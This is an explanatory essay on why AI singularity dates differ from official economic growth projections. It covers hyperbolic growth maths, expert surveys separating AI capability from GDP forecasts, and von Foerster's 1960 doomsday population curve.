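# Why singularity dates differ from economic growth projections, and how to weigh them

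## What singularity dates and growth projections claim

A singularity date is a forecast of the year in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), will break so sharply with the past that earlier trends are no longer a guide. Budget offices, central banks and commercial banks routinely issue growth projections, which forecast how much an economy will produce. Both kinds of forecast cover the next few decades, and they seem to contradict each other. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects that the American economy will grow by 2.2% in 2026 and by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. *National Debt Projected to Hit 175% of GDP, Interest Totals $99 Trillion* (2026) reports that CBO expects growth to average 1.7% a year over thirty years, slipping to 1.5% by the end.

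The singularity dates come from different kinds of sources. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works for Google, named 2045 in a 2005 book and has kept to that date since, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *„Profetul” singularității*. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to 12,000 years of world output and found that the curve reaches infinity around 2047. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when AI will make the world economy grow about ten times faster than now. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios, including one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who gives the earliest date.

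| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Growth of 30% a year or more | End of this decade | None given ("could") | AI sets off an "intelligence explosion" |
| Kurzweil, in Mediafax | People merge with AI | 2045 | None given | None stated |
| Roodman | World output reaches infinity on a fitted curve | 2047 (95% range: 16 years either way) | 50% by 2047, inside the model | The long-run pattern continues |
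| Cotra, in Davidson | AI drives world growth to 20–30% a year | 2050 and 2100 | About 50% and about 80% | None stated |
| CBO | US output grows by 1.8% a year on average | 2027–2036 | Central projection | Tax and spending laws stay generally unchanged |

Two of the four singularity dates have no probability attached, which makes them hard to score or combine with other estimates. Roodman's has one, but his range leaves out any doubt about whether the curve has the right form. The dates also refer to such different events that they do not really form a series. For example, people could merge with machines in a year of 2% growth.

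### Output, productivity and the baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is adjusted for changes in prices, and every growth rate below is real unless stated otherwise. Singularity forecasts that mention growth usually refer to gross world product, which is GDP for the whole world. Coefficient Giving, which published Roodman's and Davidson's work when it was called Open Philanthropy, describes gross world product as world population times average income. It can therefore double because the population doubles or because average income does.

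The "normal" rate of growth depends on what is being measured. Davidson puts growth in GDP per person at the technological frontier, which usually means the United States, at about 2% a year since 1900. World output has grown by about 3% a year over the same period, because population has risen and poorer countries have been catching up. CBO's 1.8% is for total American output, with a labour force that hardly grows. A world forecast of 3% therefore doesn't imply more optimism about technology than CBO's 1.8%.

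Economists account for GDP growth by subtracting the combined growth of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software). The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If an economy has 1% more workers and 1% more capital than last year and produces 2% more, its TFP has risen by about 1%. Labour productivity, or output per worker, is a looser measure because it also rises when workers get more equipment, even if nobody has learned to do anything better. Roodman recounts that economists needed the stricter measure because industrial countries got more out of a given amount of labour and capital in 1950 than in 1870, which more workers and factories could not explain.

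A baseline projection is an institution's central forecast of output, usually built from recent trends in labour, capital and productivity. The baseline from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) covers the budget and the economy for the current year and the next ten, assuming laws on taxes and spending generally stay as they are. CBO already includes a small effect from AI in its growth forecast, a productivity boost of 0.1 percentage point, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

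A central projection, such as the baseline of 1.8%, describes the middle of the distribution and gives very little information about the far tail, where the singularity dates fall. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives growth in 2026 a two-thirds chance of landing between 0.5% and 3.9%, a wide range for a single year that had already begun.

### What the rates amount to

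Percentages hide the size of the disagreement, and doubling times show it better. An economy that grows at a constant rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 1.8% that is 39 years. At 3.5%, about twice the baseline rate, it is 20 years, and at 30% it is 2.6 years. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well for the first two and poorly for the third.)

Over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, growth of 1.8% a year multiplies output by about 1.5, growth of 3.5% by about 2.3, and growth of 30% by about 540. CBO's budget figures imply an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion in 2026, which at these rates would reach about $49 trillion, $73 trillion and $17,000 trillion by 2050 in today's prices. At either of the first two rates, the United States would be a richer version of the present country. It is hard to say what it would be like after growing 30% a year, or whether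 prices and GDP would still mean much.

Officials debate growth rates at the bottom of this scale. CBO's director said in October 2026 that it is "probably not plausible" for growth alone to steady the federal debt, since that would need 5–6% a year, as Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of 3%. The growth rate in the boldest AI scenarios is about five times the rate the director considers probably implausible.

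### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

All the arithmetic above assumes exponential growth, in which the percentage rate and the doubling time stay fixed. Even growth at 30% a year is exponential if the rate stays at 30%. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger, so doubling times shrink. If they shrink fast enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

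Two hypothetical economies each start with an output of 1 and take 25 years to double. Every later doubling also takes 25 years in the exponential economy, while in the hyperbolic one each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Output reaches | Exponential: after | Hyperbolic: after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 4 | 50 years | 37.5 years |
| 8 | 75 years | 43.8 years |
| 16 | 100 years | 46.9 years |
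| 1,024 | 250 years | 49.95 years |
| Infinity | Never | 50 years |

For the first 25 years, an observer with rough data might not be able to tell the two economies apart. All of the hyperbolic economy's dramatic growth comes in the second 25 years, and most of that in the last five.

The growth rate can be written as *g* = *aY*^*b*, where *Y* is output and *a* is a positive constant. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, output reaches infinity after 1/(*b* × *g*₀) years, where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. The economy in the table has *b* = 1 and starts at 2% a year, which gives 1/0.02, or 50 years. If *b* were 0.5, it would take 100 years. The date is therefore very sensitive to how strongly the economy's size feeds back into growth.

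Roodman gives a worked example of how an economy could behave like this. The economy has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and it produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double every input. Doubling the first three doubles output, as adding a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, because the same inputs now produce twice as much, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. In the generation after that, each input rises by 36, from 6 to 42, and output reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output has multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

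The spiral of accelerating growth depends on technology improving faster as the economy gets richer. If technology improves at a fixed rate instead, the spiral stops and growth becomes steady. This happens in the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, where the modeller sets the pace of technical progress outside the model. Most long-range projections use models of this family. Whether a model projects steady growth or a singularity therefore depends largely on whether it assumes that richer economies make faster technical progress.

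A hyperbolic curve can be worth taking seriously even if output never becomes infinite. Roodman points out that real innovations take time to spread, and that an economy moving in finite steps, like the one in his example, reaches very large numbers but never infinity. He interprets the date at which the curve goes vertical as a sign that, around that time, the model stops being accurate and something it left out takes over. The result could be a boom or a collapse.

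### Three meanings of "singularity"

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a finite date at which a curve reaches infinity. Roodman's 2047 is one example. Another is Friday 13 November 2026, which the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues jokingly derived in 1960 from a curve for world population.

A second meaning of the singularity concerns machines that improve machines faster than people can follow. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that accelerating technology was bringing humanity towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. I. J. Good described the mechanism as an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than people designs an even cleverer one, and so on. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted such machines within thirty years. Kurzweil also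 uses this meaning when he gives the date 2045. He means a point after which technology moves too fast for anyone to picture what follows, though he expects people to keep up by putting some of the machinery into their own brains. None of these definitions includes a quantity of economic output.

Economists who write about AI mostly use "singularity", if at all, to mean a large jump in economic growth. The usual term is explosive growth, which Davidson defines as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Cotra's threshold is slightly lower, at 20–30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it rose to 95 the next year, growth would be about 36%,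 but output would still be below its earlier peak.

A singularity in one of the three senses can happen without the others. An economy that jumped to 30% growth and stayed there would meet Davidson's criterion but never reach infinity. AI systems could also redesign one another rapidly inside a few companies for some time before output statistics showed much effect. The dates differ even on a single curve, since the hyperbolic economy in the table first grows by 30% within a year about four years before it reaches infinity. An economist therefore can't tell whether to disagree with a singularity date without knowing which event it refers to.

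### When two forecasts contradict each other

Kurzweil also predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, while CBO expects growth of 1.8% a year through 2036. These forecasts don't directly conflict, because the first is about what machines can do and the second is about what an economy produces, and it takes a further premise to infer growth from capability. Many people hold both kinds of view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, which is slightly above the usual official baselines.

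Growth forecasts can also appear to conflict when one of them is conditional. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume "rapid" AI progress, with systems that surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, their growth forecast rose from about 2.5% to around 4%. These forecasts are compatible. For example, if an economist expects 4% growth under rapid progress and 2.1% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a one-in-five chance, her overall forecast is about 2.5%.

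Two forecasts contradict each other only if they concern the same quantity, place and period, under compatible conditions. Forecasts of American growth in 2027 are a clear example, and a single published statistic will show which was closer. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, forecast 5%, as Chinn (2026) notes in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts growth below 2% that year, and the big banks' forecasts run from 1.9% to 2.5%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

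Aschenbrenner's scenario also conflicts with the baseline if we treat it as a forecast for the United States, though he says only that it "could" happen. A single year of 30% growth between 2027 and 2036, with 1.8% in the other nine, would raise the decade's average to 4.3%, or roughly 6% in nominal terms if inflation is near 2%. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal growth will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. One year of 30% growth would put the average above that range, and Aschenbrenner's scenario involves well more than one. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP in total over ten years, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

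A singularity date can conflict with a growth projection even if it falls after the projection ends. Roodman's 2047 is eleven years after CBO's ten-year window closes, but his fitted line has world output reaching $500 trillion by 2037, up from about $74 trillion in 2019. That requires growth of about 11% a year for eighteen years. It is very hard to see how the American economy could grow at CBO's projected 1.8% while the world economy grew that fast.

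## Separating the forecast of AI capability from the forecast of economic output

Most singularity dates are too vague to compare with a growth projection. To check a forecast afterwards, we need to know the event, a threshold for deciding whether it has happened, the date, the probability, and any condition the forecaster attached. The sentence "The singularity will arrive by 2045" gives only the date, while CBO's baseline gives nearly all of this information.

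AI capability alone does not raise GDP. An AI system has to be able to do a task (capability) and do it about as dependably as a person, for no more money (reliability and cost). Firms then have to put it to work (adoption), and the extra production has to show up in the national accounts (measured output). The first step in comparing a singularity date with a growth projection is therefore to write a separate claim for each stage.

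### A vague date, rewritten

Suppose someone says "the singularity will arrive by 2045" and means explosive growth caused by AI. Her full forecast might look like the table below. The probabilities are illustrative, and all assume that no war or law stops AI development for more than two years.

| Stage | Event and threshold | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system completes 90% of a fixed set of office projects that each take a skilled person a month | End of 2035 | 70% |
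| Reliability and cost | Such systems cost no more than people on those projects and make no more serious errors | End of 2037 | 80%, given capability |
| Adoption | AI does at least half of the work that made up the world's wage bill in 2025 | End of 2042 | 50%, given both rows above |
| Measured output | World output in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year | End of 2045 | 20%, given all rows above |

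Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5.6%. This forecast is conditional on no long halt. If she gives a halt a 10% chance and thinks it would rule out explosive growth by 2045, her unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 5.6%, or about 5%. So although she believes AI will probably be able to do month-long office projects by 2035, her central forecast for GDP could be quite close to CBO's.

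Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can underestimate the chance of explosive growth in two ways. First, each probability has to assume that the earlier stages have already happened. If AI had taken over half of all work by 2042, that would show a great deal about how fast AI spreads, and forecasters should then think explosive growth more likely than they do today. Estimating every stage using only what is known now, and then multiplying, will therefore give too low an answer. Second, the product covers only one route to explosive growth. Growth could also come from AI in a small number of very important jobs, and the probability of that has to be added separately.

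The capability threshold is the hardest to specify. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) complains that there is no standard definition and that people use "strong AI", "transformative AI", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He thinks the best concrete measure is probably the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research organisation METR tracks this measure. Forecasters can then ask what happens to the economy when AI can do a one-month task.

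Cunningham also arranges the available data on AI into a "waterfall" that starts with benchmark scores, followed by experiments on how much AI speeds up workers, surveys of adoption, records of what people use AI for, and finally changes in hiring and wages. He finds plenty of data at each level but few theories of how one level affects the next. Many people have published forecasts of capability, but far fewer have published forecasts of GDP, employment or wages.

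The most common error in this subject is to read a capability date as a GDP forecast, partly because so few economic forecasts exist. If a researcher predicts human-level AI by 2030, a reader who concludes that the researcher expects explosive growth in the 2030s has assumed three intermediate stages that the prediction did not cover.

Forecasters often separate AI capability from economic output. Cunningham found that median forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2025 had AI capabilities advancing rapidly while economic variables stayed relatively flat. He adds that smooth medians are hard to interpret. They could come from people who expect little to happen, or from people who expect dramatic effects but are unsure when, or disagree with one another.

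### A survey that separated the stages

One way to separate the two forecasts is to ask the same people about both capability and output. Karger and colleagues did this between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers, and the superforecasters were people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. They then forecast American GDP growth and other quantities, once without assuming any scenario and once for each scenario, assuming it had come about.

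| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Make rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories; do almost all five-day freelance software jobs; drive anywhere that people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
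| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days; write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities rather than adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. They counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios therefore specify capability, reliability and cost, but leave respondents to judge adoption and measured output.

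The average economist gives a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, so the median growth forecast of 2.5% does not imply that these economists expect AI to stall.

The next table gives each group's median growth forecasts. Brackets, where given, show the group's median forecasts for the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a typical respondent thinks growth has an 80% chance of falling between them.

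| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0%) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The "around 4%" in the paper's abstract is a round figure for experts in general, and the economists' forecast is a little lower. The AI experts are the most bullish group, but even when they assume that machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s is 5.3%. Their 90th percentile is 9.3%, less than a third of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Some individuals forecast much higher growth, but no group's median is close to that threshold.

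The economists forecast higher growth in the rapid scenario, but they are less certain about it. Their 80% range for 2025–2029 is 3 percentage points wide unconditionally and 4.3 points wide in the rapid scenario. The two ranges overlap a great deal, so an observer who saw 3% growth in 2029 could infer very little about which scenario had occurred.

The economists' other answers show that they expect slow adoption to limit AI's effect on output. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of American work hours in 2024. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist expects this share to reach 10.1% by 2030 unconditionally, and only 24.2% in the rapid scenario, in which AI could by then do most work as cheaply and reliably as people. For 2050, the forecasts are 40% unconditionally and 62% in the rapid scenario. Slow adoption was also the reason economists gave most often for expecting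 modest growth, ahead of an ageing population and shortages of chips and energy.

Falling employment also reduces growth. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62.6% in January 2025. They also expect output per worker to grow by 4% a year around 2050, half a percentage point faster than GDP. A shrinking share of adults in work would help explain why GDP grows more slowly.

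### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The researchers then removed 26 people who didn't meet their criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably explains much of the low response, although it paid experts $100 an hour. Superforecasters were much more likely to take part, with 38 of 54 doing so.

Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and only two came from the list of well-known economists such as Nobel laureates. Compared with everyone on the invitation list, the participants were younger, less experienced and more often European, and they had fewer publications in leading journals. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to participants from underrepresented regions and experience levels, and the results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting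 can't correct for differences in opinion between economists from the same region with the same level of experience. Economists willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may well take AI more seriously than those who ignored the invitation. With only 27 people from AI companies, the survey is also weak evidence of what the industry believes.

The researchers themselves raise another possible bias, which is that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates displayed prominently on the survey's screens. An economist looking at a chart showing growth of around 2% or 3% might hesitate to enter 15%.

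### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different economic effects. Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters.

The researchers began by fitting a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for GDP growth, both for the unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario. They had asked for percentiles only in those two cases, so they calculated the combined forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios. An unconditional forecast is a weighted average across scenarios. If an economist expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, she must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86, or about 2.4%, in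 the slow and moderate scenarios taken together. A similar calculation gives the variance. For some economists it came out negative, which means that their answers were inconsistent or that the bell curve was the wrong shape. The researchers had to drop these forecasts, which made up 11% to 21% of the total, depending on the survey question.

They then pooled the remaining curves and applied a standard identity, the law of total variance:

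Total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Both parts can be split again into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists, which gives four sources of variance in the GDP forecasts.

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
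| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed. About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement concerns economic growth within a given AI scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

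Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them give the slow scenario a probability of 60% or more, and another quarter give it less than 17%. This disagreement adds little to the variance in their growth forecasts because they think capability makes little difference to growth. The variance between scenarios is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *d* is how much rapid progress changes growth. With *p* at 14% and *d* at 0.9 percentage points, this comes to about 0.1. The total variance is about 2.2 (a standard deviation of 1.49 points, squared), so the choice of scenario accounts for around 5% of it, as in the table. If economists expected 30% growth under rapid progress, *d* would be almost 28 points and the variance between scenarios about 92, so disagreement about the arrival of capable AI would matter far more.

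A second survey is consistent with this. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls computer scientists, economists and others about AI, asked its members about the same scenarios. They gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### The case that capability is the main dispute

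Cunningham, an economist, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his view that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and less over its present effects, the speed of adoption, or how well AI services can replace human ones.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much growth AI will add, ranging from 0.07 percentage points a year to about 30. Twelve are below 3 points. The lowest is Acemoglu's, and Cunningham argues that Acemoglu and some of the others effectively assume AI will not improve. The two largest estimates assume AI will be able to do everything. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year in a scenario where AI automates all work within twenty years. The GATE model, from the research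 group Epoch, projects full automation in 2034 and growth of around 30%.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares some of the same estimates and also begins with the question of which jobs AI can automate. This evidence makes Cunningham's view plausible. Two economists could agree on every equation and still publish very different numbers if one assumes today's AI and the other assumes machines that can do every job.

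A published number may not be its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally predict 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. The 30% is a conditional forecast, which the model produces under some reasonable assumptions. Erdil expects such growth to take longer and doubts that the model is exactly right.

The findings of Cunningham and of Karger and colleagues could therefore both be right. Cunningham compared modellers who had each chosen their own assumption about capability, so a large part of the spread was bound to come from that choice. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three assumptions and looked at the spread that was left. We can't infer much about either group from the other's result.

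Some features of the survey probably also make disagreement about capability look smaller than it is:

- The scenarios stop at 2030. One respondent may expect AI to keep improving for twenty years after that, while another expects it to level off. If their growth forecasts for 2050 differ as a result, the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics.
- The variance calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who thinks slow progress likely will forecast lower growth for the combined scenario than one who leans towards moderate progress, and this too counts as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is fairly small for 2030, when the two scenarios' median growth rates are only 0.6 points apart.
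- Each scenario covers both thinking and physical work. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could have different machines in mind under the same label, which would weaken their case against Cunningham. They believe the effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.
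- The researchers capped the pooled distributions at 10% growth so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. This is reasonable for studying typical economists. But the cap treats a forecast of 30% as if it were 10%, and it therefore shrinks the very answers that would make the arrival of capable AI important.

The survey is good evidence of mainstream economists' views about the years to 2030. Extending it to their dispute with people who expect explosive growth would be a stretch, since hardly any of those people seem to have taken part. Even so, the economists forecast growth of only 3.3% under the rapid scenario, which is extreme, so a large part of that wider dispute must be about economics as well as AI capability.

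### How much each disagreement moves the forecast

Economists can also model the step from capability to output directly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes a path for AI capabilities from 2026 to 2030 and calculates what it implies for GDP, wages and unemployment. It has "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios, and in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Turning such results into an unconditional forecast requires estimating how likely each scenario is.

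The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey estimated both the probability of each AI scenario and the economic growth that would follow. Their median forecasts for growth in labour productivity around 2050 are 2.0% a year after slow AI progress, 3.0% after moderate progress and 4.0% after rapid progress. The table below weights these forecasts by the economists' average probabilities for each scenario, and then changes the assumptions. When the probability of rapid progress rises to 50%, the slow and moderate scenarios share the remaining 50% in their original proportions.

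| Assumptions | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' own figures | 38.6% × 2.0 | 47.4% × 3.0 | 14.0% × 4.0 | 2.75% |
| Rapid progress is more likely | 22.4% × 2.0 | 27.6% × 3.0 | 50.0% × 4.0 | 3.3% |
| Rapid progress has a larger effect | 38.6% × 2.0 | 47.4% × 3.0 | 14.0% × 20.0 | 5.0% |
| Both | 22.4% × 2.0 | 27.6% × 3.0 | 50.0% × 20.0 | 11.3% |

Making rapid progress more than three times as likely adds about half a point to expected growth. Even certainty that it will happen would raise the average only to 4.0%, because that is the most these economists expect from it. Leaving the probability at 14% and supposing that rapid progress would bring growth of 20% adds more than two points. Somebody who has just become convinced that highly capable AI is coming soon should therefore change her growth forecast by an amount that depends almost entirely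 on what she thinks such AI would do to the economy. (These are averages of growth rates. Averaging the levels of output that the scenarios lead to gives the fast scenario still more influence over long periods.)

The first weighted average, 2.75%, is slightly higher than the 2.5% that the median economist gave unconditionally. The economists' answers could still be consistent, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, and medians don't combine the way averages do. Even one person's median and average forecasts can be far apart. A forecaster who gives an 86% chance to growth of 2% and a 14% chance to growth of 20% has an average forecast of about 4.5%, but her median forecast is 2%, which on its own would make her look sceptical of rapid growth.

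## Dates derived from long-run growth curves

Some researchers derive singularity dates from long-run growth data rather than from opinions about AI. They fit a curve to thousands of years of population or economic output, extend it, and find the year in which it goes vertical. Their dates range from 2004 to 2060, and much of the spread comes from choices about the data and the shape of the curve.

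### How a curve gives a date

The date comes from the hyperbolic growth rule introduced earlier, in which the growth rate is *aY*^*b*. Written as a change in *Y* per year, with *B* for *b*, the rule is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*B*)

where *Y* can be population as well as output.

To find the date, it is easiest to follow *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks to zero as *Y* goes to infinity. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −*B* × *Y*^(−*B*−1) × *aY*^(1+*B*). The powers of *Y* cancel and leave −*aB*, so *Y*^(−*B*) falls by the same amount every year. It starts at *Y*₀^(−*B*) and therefore reaches zero after *Y*₀^(−*B*)/(*aB*) years. The starting growth rate *g*₀ is *aY*₀^*B*, which turns this into the formula given earlier:

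time left = 1/(*B* × *g*₀)

If an economy starts out growing at 3% a year, its growth curve reaches infinity in 33 years when *B* is 1 and in 67 years when *B* is 0.5. Each doubling takes 1/2^*B* times as long as the one before it, or half as long when *B* is 1 and 71% as long when *B* is 0.5. The table gives the length of each doubling in years from that 3% start.

| *B* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All doublings together |
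|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | Never end |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 33.3 |

Statisticians can measure today's growth rate fairly well, but they can't observe *B* directly. They have to estimate it from data in which the growth rate has changed a great deal. A few decades of modern statistics don't contain enough change, so the people who fit these curves use data going back to the Stone Age, even though the oldest data are the least reliable.

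### Infinite population in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this equation to people. They argued that animals which can't communicate mostly get in one another's way as their numbers rise, whereas people can cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes, they used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that *B* was about 1. Their fitted formula was

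*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026. The day itself, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out. The statistical margin was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect famine to stop the process, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported his alternative, that people would be "squeezed to death".

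The table compares the formula with what happened. The actual figures are rounded.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
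| 2023 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% |

For about three decades the formula underestimated world population. Umpleby lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms found population still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2000 the formula's estimate was 12% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

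The growth rate showed the formula failing much earlier than the population level did. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula implies growth of 2.1% around 1980 and faster growth every year after that. Anyone who compared growth rates in the early 1980s could have seen that growth was no longer accelerating, even though the population was still larger than the formula predicted. A level reflects accumulated past growth, so it can stay on a curve for years after the process behind the curve has changed.

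### Why more people meant faster growth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave an influential explanation for the acceleration. The technical paper behind the 2047 date, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), builds on it. Kremer starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If one farmer in a thousand thinks of a better plough, a world with twice as many farmers gets twice as many better ploughs, and everyone can copy all of them. Technology therefore improves faster with more people. In a world near subsistence, better technology doesn't make people richer for long, because they raise more children until income per person is back where it was. Population then grows in step with technology. So doubling the population doubles the rate of invention, which doubles the growth rate of the population, and that is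 the equation above with *B* equal to 1.

Kremer fitted the equation to population estimates for the million years up to 1960. He estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. This is higher than von Foerster's estimate, though both values imply a finite date.

The explanation requires extra output to produce more people, and in the second half of the twentieth century it largely stopped doing so. Kremer's data end just before this change. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's account, in which better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

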